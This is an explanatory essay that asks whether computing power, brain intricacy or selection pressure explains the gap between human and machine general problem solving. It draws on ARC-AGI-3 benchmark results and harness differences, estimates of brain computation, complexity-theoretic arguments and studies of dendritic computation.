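# Computing power, brain intricacy and selection pressure as explanations of the gap between human and machine problem solving

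## What the gap is and what could explain it

People often solve new kinds of problems with little practice and no instructions. For example, someone given an unfamiliar board game without its rules will try a few moves, watch what happens and guess how to win. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have long been worse at this, even while they outplayed every human at chess, where their designers had settled the rules and the goal in advance. One explanation is that machines lack computing power. Another is that the brain is more intricate than any current system, and a third is that evolution selected humans for general ability while developers train machines for something else. Each explanation implies a different remedy.

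General problem solving is solving kinds of problems that one has not specifically prepared for, and it includes working out what the goal is. Psychologists have long drawn a related distinction between fluid abilities, which depend as little as possible on prior knowledge, and crystallised abilities, such as vocabulary. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace this distinction to Raymond Cattell in 1943. Preparation is a matter of degree, because people draw on past experience and AI systems on their training, so a test can only keep it low.

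The gap is the difference between people and current AI systems in general problem solving. One can measure it by the share of new tasks a system solves, or by how much experience the system needs before it solves them, counted in attempts, observations or examples. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions of intelligence proposed for comparing humans with machines, and treats problem-solving ability and learning efficiency as separate definitions. The two measures can give different results, as a recent test shows.

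### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 as a benchmark for comparing AI systems. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues say that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions. The player gets no list of objects, rules or stated goal, and no reward for partial progress, and has to act to find out what the actions do. Successive levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles, so a player who got through the first level by luck will struggle later. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games that the foundation uses for its own evaluations, and another 55 for a competition. Keeping most of the games out of circulation guards against systems that have memorised them, but developers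 can still train systems on similar games.

Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game, though this describes people collectively rather than each individual. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up.

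If that human baseline is *h* actions for a level and the AI system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for the level, capped at 115%. It scores zero if it fails to complete the level. Later levels count for more within a game, and the final score is the average over games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which sets out this rule, gives the example of a person who finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI system that takes 100. Counting only completed levels would show no gap between them, but the system scores (10/100)², or 1%, because it needed ten times as much experience of the game.

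The test's 2025 preview shows why its makers cared about this. The organisers ranked entries by the number of levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the time limits allowed a program up to 96,000 steps in a single game. Under these rules, a program could succeed by using far more experience than a person would need. The final version's squared penalty gives such a program almost no credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system that takes twice as many actions as a human keeps only a quarter of the credit.

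The same paper notes that the scoring rule counts only actions in the game, so a system can compute for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. A high score is therefore evidence that a system uses experience efficiently, but not much evidence that it uses computation efficiently.

### How wide the gap is now

When the foundation released the benchmark, the best score it had verified for a leading model was 0.51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and the technology site The Decoder reported that it had solved five games no model had solved before. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize also obtained a score of 99.9% with the same model on the same games.

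The two Astra figures come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each observation from the game to the model, carries the model's chosen action back, and determines how much of its own earlier work the model can still see. It doesn't change the model itself. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and the rest of the reasoning it produced before an action is gone by the next move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the reasoning between moves. When the history grows too long, it condenses the older part instead of cutting it off.

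OpenAI had pressed the point in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which shows GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard setup, without special settings, to keep comparisons between companies fair. It now publishes both kinds of score, which are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness.

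Scores have risen since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures from early December for three newer models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. It is a second-hand account on a small news site, so the December rows below deserve less trust than the others.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
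| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra could have scored 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than people use, or by matching people on some levels and never finishing the others, so the score is not the share of games it solved. The second explanation is probably closer to the truth. ARC Prize observes that leading models tend either to fail at a game or, once they understand how it works, to play it with about as few actions as a person.

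The Provider Adapter column seems the better measure of the gap between people and machines, because the human players kept their memories between moves. By that measure, the difference in success on these games has nearly disappeared. The Standard harness is better for ranking companies, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should be able to cope with it.

A harness can also contribute too much for a score to measure the model alone. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write out the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what it has seen, and use it to plan. Their harness scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% in the official set-up. These are the team's own figures, which ARC Prize has not verified. Even if they are correct, people supplied a good part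 of the method, the idea of treating an unknown game as a physicist treats an unknown law, so the scores reflect the model and the harness together.

The number of actions machines need, which is the measure of experience, has changed just as fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, equates using fewer actions with learning more efficiently, and ARC Prize expected this measure to still separate humans from machines even after machines had begun to finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

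That result covers only experience inside the game. Before its first move, Astra had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The gap by the second measure is still very wide if that training counts as experience, but Astra has closed it on this benchmark if only experience with the new task counts. Both ways of counting are legitimate, and people who disagree about whether machines "learn like humans" are often counting differently.

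It is also unclear how far the games represent problems in general. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as a lowest common denominator of the demands that real tasks make: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. ARC Prize is more cautious about Astra's success, noting that the games have fixed mechanics and a definite end. It does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter essay from November 2026, reaches a similar view from less formal tests of Claude Fable 5.2, which ranged from reprogramming a small keyboard to planning a business. It calls the model "almost" an AGI for work at a computer, but says it still falls well behind people in important areas. So some gap remains,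 but it is narrower and more uneven than the one the three explanations originally had to explain. The rise from 0.5% to nearly 100% within a year already counts against any explanation that would have ruled it out.

### Three explanations

The brain's signalling cells, called neurons, each receive signals from many others and send a brief electrical pulse onwards when the total is large enough. Neurons influence one another at junctions called synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in how strongly synapses transmit. An artificial neural network does arithmetic that loosely resembles this. Each of its units multiplies incoming numbers by stored weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights and a few similar stored numbers are the network's parameters. In training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts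 the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Large language models, the kind of network behind GPT-6 Astra, learn first by predicting the next piece of a text, and then from rewards for the answers and actions their developers want.

The first explanation is that machines have lagged because they had too little computation, memory and running time, in training or when tackling a task. If so, the gap should shrink as these amounts grow. Limits on these resources are called computational constraints, whatever design uses them. Engineers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, and speed in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. Pothos and Widdows write that artificial agents exceed people in essentially every processing characteristic, including speed and memory. This doesn't refute the explanation,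 because they mean the abilities that psychologists test, such as how fast someone takes in and retrieves information. A chatbot could recall a fact faster than any person while running on hardware that performs fewer operations per second than a brain does. Estimates of the brain's computation differ enormously, so it is unclear whether the hardware actually performs fewer.

The second possible explanation is intricacy, the amount of distinct, functionally relevant structure in a system's units, wiring and learning machinery, as opposed to its size. A good deal of the brain's detail may serve only to nourish and repair cells, and that detail would not count. Neurons come in many types with different shapes and chemistry, brain regions differ in how they connect, and several chemical signals influence when and where synapses change. A typical language model, by contrast, repeats nearly the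 same block of arithmetic dozens of times, and one general procedure adjusts all its parameters. If the brain's extra structure helps it learn, a machine with the same number of operations but a simpler structure will do worse.

The third explanation attributes the gap to selection pressure, which is whatever the search process that produced a system rewards. In evolution, the search runs over generations, and natural selection preserves variants that leave more descendants. In AI, the search is training, and developers determine the reward by choosing the objective and the tasks. According to this explanation, human ancestors kept running into problems that no inherited habit could solve, and those who handled them well had more surviving children. A language model is rewarded for predicting text and for completing the kinds of tasks its developers included, so it may become superb at those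 tasks and poor at everything else. If this is right, new training could close the gap without any change to the hardware or design.

The explanations can overlap. For example, selection pressure may well have produced the brain's intricacy, in which case evidence for one explanation can look like evidence for the other.

### What "alone" claims

The strongest version of the first explanation is that computing power alone accounts for the gap. Taken literally, this means that any two systems with equal computing power would have equal ability, regardless of their design or training. A single pair of systems with equal computing power and unequal ability would be enough to refute it.

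Such pairs are easy to find. A data centre that multiplies random numbers for a month can perform as many operations as one that trains a language model for a month, but it produces no learning. No serious defender of the claim means to deny this. A fairer version covers only designs and training that someone would sensibly use, and holds that differences among these matter little compared with differences in computation.

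The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against even the fairer version. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $18,817, and 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098. On the games that the model solved under both, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text in which a language model reads and writes. The better result took less computation, with the same model and therefore the same training. However, memory is also a computational quantity, and the Standard harness restricts what the model can remember. So the comparison is stronger evidence against explanations based only on the number of operations than against those that also include memory.

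ARC Prize also ran a competition alongside its own tests. Entrants build systems for the purpose and, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, run them under strict limits on computation. According to Faisal, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the press release of the Austrian team that came second, reports that the team finished 1.40 points behind. Both teams scored higher than Astra did in the Standard harness. The scores are not strictly comparable because the games were different, and systems built for one benchmark have had the specific preparation that general problem solving excludes. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that design matters little.

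A much weaker claim is that computation is necessary, meaning that below some amount, no design or training would give a machine human ability. This is compatible with the previous two paragraphs. A car needs fuel to move, but cars with full tanks still differ in speed. Refuting the weaker claim would take a system that matches people across the board on very little computation, and nobody has one. Evidence that scores rise with computation supports necessity at most, yet writers frequently offer it as support for the claim that computation alone explains the gap.

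Many people who stress computing power probably hold a position between these two, that extra computation can make up for a simpler design or less suitable training. This does not imply that equal computation gives equal ability, since a system needs more computation the more structure it lacks. Someone who thinks the brain's intricacy is important can agree, but add that the extra computation needed may be impractically large.

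## The case that computing power explains the gap

The view that machines mainly lack computing power long predates today's large networks. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, forecast the arrival of human-level machines by estimating how many calculations a brain performs per second and working out when affordable computers would perform as many. Both men answered the objection that a fast computer still needs the right software. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) recounts that Kurzweil gave a chapter of a book to software, while Moravec wrote, "I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Moravec thought that programs improve about as fast as researchers get better machines to try them on. If so, early AI programs disappointed mostly because they ran on computers far weaker than a brain.

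The modern version counts the computation used in training instead of the speed of the computer. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, claimed in 2022 that the capability of the best systems, living or artificial, is roughly proportional to *P* = *C* × *T*, where *C* is the number of operations in one step and *T* is the number of steps over which the system learns. He estimated that a honey bee's brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations while it matures, a raven's 2×10²² and a human's 10²⁵. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3×10²³ to train, which puts it between the raven and the human. Cannell projected the growth of training runs forward and expected AI systems to become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032.

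Cannell's best argument is historical. People once thought that planning, as in chess, needed something special about the human mind, then vision, and then language. He argues that in each case, known methods succeeded once someone ran them on enough hardware. He also sees no sign of a component in the human brain that other primates lack, and concludes that ours is a larger primate brain with a longer childhood to train it.

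Cannell's claim covers only designs and learning methods that are flexible and efficient, with memory in proportion to their data. He doesn't think operations alone are enough, and his table includes the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed the equivalent of 5×10²⁸ FLOP between 2018 and 2022 and learned nothing. The table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no common test ranks a honey bee against a speech recogniser, so the ordering rests partly on judgement. And the AI systems that used more computation were mostly newer, with better designs and more data, so the trend can't show how much of the improvement came from computation.

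### How much computation a brain needs

Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be lower. He compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough to build a bridge, though fewer might also be enough.

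He tried four methods. The one he trusts most, the mechanistic method, adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signalling in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), goes through the steps. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Each neuron sends out a pulse, or spike, somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, a lower rate than many earlier estimates assumed. Multiplying synapses by spikes gives the number of times per second that a spike arrives at a synapse:

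10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

In a simple model, an arriving spike adds a stored weight to the receiving neuron's total, which takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computation. The same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, since 10¹¹ neurons at those rates again total 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The highest rate would be enough for a detailed model of the electric currents across a cell's membrane, which is more detail than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

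Learning could add to the computing power required, but many changes at synapses happen slowly, so he thinks they probably need less than the signalling does. He also leaves out chemical signals that spread between cells, electric fields and several other mechanisms. These may well matter to thought, but they are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes, so he doubts they would raise the total much.

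Any of these steps could be wrong. The estimate could be too low, because spikes may carry information in their exact timing, which would need a finer simulation. One attempt to model single neurons as deep networks could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimate could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. The brain also had to evolve from living cells within a tight energy budget, without ever starting from scratch. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger, but he admits that experts start from different assumptions. Some trust simple models until they fail, while others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't.

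The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up the computing power required to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons or energy use, so his figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. But he assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion. Newer networks that predict the retina's output more fully need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. This suggests that the mechanistic range is too low, but the evidence is weak, partly because nobody has shown that the retina's job needs networks that large.

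The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7×10²¹ erasures per second. If every operation a computer would need to copy erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many of these operations per second. The fourth method, which Carlsmith only sketches, would estimate the brain's computation from how much information its parts send one another.

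He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are one person's degrees of confidence, not measurements, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

### Three budgets

Carlsmith's figure is a rate, the computation needed to run a brain for one second. Comparing machines with people also requires the computation a brain performs while it learns and the computation evolution used to produce it. Arguments about computing power often compare one of these three quantities with the wrong machine figure.

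Running speed is the easiest to check. In 2020, one of Nvidia's V100 chips cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached 10¹⁵ for about $100,000. The Fugaku supercomputer performed 4×10¹⁷. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, hardware was by then fast enough to run a human-level system, but nobody knew what to run. A shortage of FLOP/s also can't explain why nobody in 2020 had a simulated roundworm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986.

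The second budget covers lifetime learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of about 30. Stopping at 18 would nearly halve this, a small change beside the other uncertainties. The right machine figure to set against it is the total for a training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such runs, estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model it released in July 2025. That is 500 times the lifetime budget. For the two to be equal, the brain would have to perform 5×10²⁶ / 10⁹, or 5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is five times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

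| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 5×10¹⁷ | 5×10²⁶ | the same |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times less |

So the largest training runs have probably used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, though Carlsmith's doubts leave a real chance that they haven't. Cannell's estimate for a lifetime is higher, at 10²⁵ operations, because he counts the brain's sparse activity as equivalent to about 100 times as many operations on an ordinary chip. Even so, Grok 4's training used 50 times that amount.

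Evolution's search is the third budget. Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, estimated it in 2020 by adding up what nervous systems have computed since the first neurons appeared. She took that period as about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time and that the average one was no more complex than a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP/s:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

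The inputs are reasonable as rough figures. Six hundred million years is 1.9×10¹⁶ seconds. *C. elegans* has about 7,000 connections, so one FLOP per connection per second gives nearly 10⁴ FLOP/s. Worms dominate the total even when compared with people. Eight billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8×10²⁴, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. The computation per worm is the least certain figure. Cannell gives the same animal 10⁴ synapses updating 100 times a second, which would raise the total to 10⁴³. Cotra's sum also leaves out the bodies and surroundings through which selection acted, and anyone repeating evolution on a computer would have to simulate those too.

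Even at 10⁴¹, evolution used as much computation as 200 trillion training runs of Grok 4's size. No developer will come anywhere near that.

### Comparing the prediction with the record

If the amount of computation explains the gap, machines trained with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime should solve new problems about as well as people do. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, took 6×10²³ FLOP, so the leading models passed 10²⁴ at about that time. They were far below human ability. Even in March 2026, eight months after Grok 4 came out, the best verified score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51%.

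The rise to 62.7% over the next six months is also hard to attribute to computing power alone. Training runs grow quickly, but probably not fast enough to explain it, and changes in what developers trained the models to do seem more likely to account for much of it. The low starting score somewhat overstates the earlier gap because the Standard harness limits memory.

Cannell could fairly answer that his forecast has held up. He predicted rough equality between 2026 and 2032, and in 2026 a model used fewer actions than people on these games. He expected success to become more likely as training runs went further past the human figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, not to arrive as soon as a run reached it. He thought that projects using several orders of magnitude more computation than the brain were unlikely to fail for lack of it. Grok 4 exceeded the human figure by less than two orders of magnitude. On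 this reading, the real test comes with runs of about 10²⁸ FLOP, when a large remaining gap would count heavily against him. But the delay needs an explanation, and if developers spend those years finding better designs and training methods, then computation was only one of the things they lacked.

A defender of the computing-power explanation can also say that machines use computation differently than people do. A language model learns some law, some chemistry and dozens of languages, far more than any one person knows, so more computation needn't mean more learning about how to handle something new. This is plausible, but it concedes much to the selection-pressure explanation, because what a system learns from its computation then depends on what developers train it for.

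Another reply is based on network size. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, while the largest language models probably have a few trillion parameters, the nearest equivalent to synapses. Two learners can therefore use the same amount of computation differently, one training a huge network on little data and the other a much smaller network on an enormous amount. Larger networks learn more from each example, although measured scaling laws suggest a limit to how far increasing size alone can reduce the data needed. This reply still explains the gap by computational constraints, but it abandons Cannell's formula, in which only the product of network size and amount of data matters.

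Storage can be a tighter limit than arithmetic speed. Carlsmith notes that arithmetic units sit idle if a computer can't hold the information they need or deliver it quickly enough. He cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. A less detailed model that stored one byte per synapse would still need 100 terabytes, or more than a thousand data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Large AI companies own far more chips than that, so they could provide this much memory, though using it would be expensive.

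The physicist Steven Byrnes thinks these figures are far too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming graphics card of January 2023 could run a system as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate covers running the system, not training it, and assumes that people already know how to build it and have spent a few years making it efficient. Starting from Carlsmith's mechanistic method, he arrives at a "very conservative upper bound" of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly more than the card's 8.3×10¹³. He also argues that a brain's learned information, once compressed, takes up no more than about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes), which would fit in the card's memory.

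A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers. Few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, and the card handles such scattered work much less efficiently. This seems right about speed and might raise the cost considerably, but it doesn't affect Byrnes's argument about memory. The two sides' memory estimates differ by a factor of 8,000, depending on whether they count every synapse as a byte or only the information a person couldn't do without, which nobody has measured. If Byrnes is even roughly right, machines already have more than enough hardware, and the gap comes from not knowing the brain's methods.

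The human side of the comparison could also include the computation evolution used to produce the newborn brain. A network starts from random numbers, so perhaps the fair comparison is with evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would be enough to explain the gap. But developers can use what evolution found without repeating its search, just as an engineer can copy a wing without repeating the evolution of birds. Language models also learn from text that evolved brains wrote. Whatever evolution's computation contributed must now be present in the brain's structure or in the expectations with which a child begins to learn. A machine without these would lack the results of the search, and the other two explanations are about what those results are.

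### Whether learning can get there at all

All these arguments assume that some practical amount of computation would be enough. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, summarized their claim as saying that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI through machine learning. If they are right, the gap is explained by computational constraints that no future computer could remove.

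In their argument, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data on human behaviour. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and she wants a program no longer than *K* that behaves like a person. The standard is very low. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show any of five in a given situation, a random choice would be right 5% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better. She doesn't even have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

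Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do this, meaning no method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the situation's description. Their proof uses a known problem about examples that each pair a string of bits with one further bit. The examples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases: either a short, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems.

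If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could use it to solve the puzzle efficiently. She could give it the puzzle's examples in place of human behaviour, run it several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any program beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, the examples must be unpredictable. But the puzzle has no efficient solution, so she can't have such a method. *Reclaiming AI* concludes that AI systems made in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones.

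The difficulty with the proof is that it replaces human behaviour with the puzzle's examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that no method can learn from every possible source of examples. But Dr Ingenia needs to learn only from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could work well on such data and fail completely on the puzzle, and the proof does not show otherwise.

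Guerzhoy shows that the same argument fails when applied to other tasks. With ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in place of human behaviour, the argument would imply that no machine can practically learn to label the photographs, but machines have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level. Neural networks learned ImageNet because their design suited natural images. A built-in tendency to favour some answers over others is called an inductive bias, and the right one can make a task easy even when a blind search would be hopeless.

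Guerzhoy doubts one possible repair to the proof, which argues that human behaviour contains unlearnable examples because people can carry out any procedure, even one that scrambles its input beyond recovery. People have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. If the data include the written steps, the procedure may be much easier for a machine to learn.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof's relevance to the gap is also limited in two other ways. The theorem concerns how the computation needed grows as situations get more complicated, so it doesn't show whether situations of the size people actually face are out of reach. It also concerns imitating people, while general problem solving doesn't require a machine to behave as a person would. *Reclaiming AI* extends the theorem's conclusion to single abilities such as problem solving,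 but the extension relies on the same assumption about the data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and the designs and training that would make human-level learning practical may still be too hard to find.

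## The case that the brain's intricacy explains part of the gap

The brain is one place to look for a better design. A reader of the forum LessWrong asks, in *how do short-timeliners reason about the differences between brain and AI?*, why the brain has such complex structures if memory, data and computation are enough for general intelligence. The existence of these structures doesn't show that they are necessary, because an engineer may not need everything that evolution needed. But artificial networks leave out much of the brain's complexity. They descend from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated a neuron as a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are active. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls that model "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems.

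The claim that intricacy explains part of the gap can mean two things. It can mean that a neuron does far more arithmetic than an artificial unit, so people who compare brains with computers have undercounted the brain's operations. In that case the gap comes from a lack of computing power, and bigger machines would close it. Or it can mean that the brain is better organised, and gets more out of each operation because its parts, connections or learning methods suit the problems people face. In that case, even a machine with a thousand times more hardware would still have a worse design than the brain.

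Any structure that helps a brain solve new problems could be in single cells, in the wiring between them, or in the machinery that lets the brain learn.

### Single cells

Most neurons in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, are pyramidal cells. Each one receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, the branches that spread from the cell body. An artificial unit only adds up its inputs, but inputs to a dendrite also affect one another in ways that depend on where and when they arrive.

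Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by training artificial networks to imitate it, since a more complicated neuron should require a larger network. The neuron was a detailed computer model based on a rat pyramidal cell, with realistic dendrites and 12 kinds of channel for electric current. The team sent random spikes into its synapses and recorded the voltage at the cell body and the spikes that came out. They then trained artificial networks to predict both outputs from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

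They first tried the method on a much simpler standard model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with just one hidden unit between input and output imitated it almost perfectly.

The pyramidal cell was far harder to model. Networks that connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next failed in every arrangement the team tried. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every moment, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it didn't, the network assigned a higher spike probability to the first 99.1% of the time. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the necessary depth at five to eight layers.

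Most of the difficulty in imitating the cell came from NMDA receptors, proteins that respond to the chemical signal at a synapse. They pass more current when the surrounding stretch of dendrite is already active, and their effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. Neighbouring synapses that are active at about the same time can therefore strengthen one another's effect. When the team removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell just as well. A single hidden unit still wasn't enough, so other features of the dendrites add some complexity.

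A smaller experiment suggests that the receptors could help a single branch of a neuron respond differently depending on the order of its inputs. The team modelled nine synapses along one branch of a mouse neuron and imitated them with a neural network that had only four hidden units. One of the four responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. Sensitivity to order might help an animal recognise movement or sound, but it is much less clear how it would help someone work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

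Recordings from human cells provide similar evidence. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues studied cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found that some dendrites produce an electrical pulse that is strongest when the input just reaches the threshold and weaker when the input is greater. This could let one neuron respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which no single simple artificial unit can do. Three such units together can, so the finding suggests that one neuron can do more than one of these units, but it doesn't show that neurons can do something machines can't.

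### What a neuron that is hard to imitate implies

These experiments mainly support the view that neurons perform more operations than people had assumed. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each has 896 units. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the team worked, says that matching one cortical neuron took about 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, concluded that people had probably underestimated the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks.

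The number of units understates the cost, because each unit in such a network reads many inputs over a period of time. Carlsmith's high figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain reflects an attempt of this kind. Per neuron, it comes to

10²¹ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹¹ neurons = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

or 10 million FLOP for every millisecond. This is 10,000 times the top of his main range. If the brain really needs that much, even the largest training runs fall far short of a human lifetime's computation, and the computing-power explanation is in much better shape than it seemed.

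The figure is probably much too high. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, because their training method might have missed a smaller network that does equally well, and they searched only two families of design. The estimate also depends heavily on a single receptor, so its relevance depends on whether thinking requires what that receptor adds.

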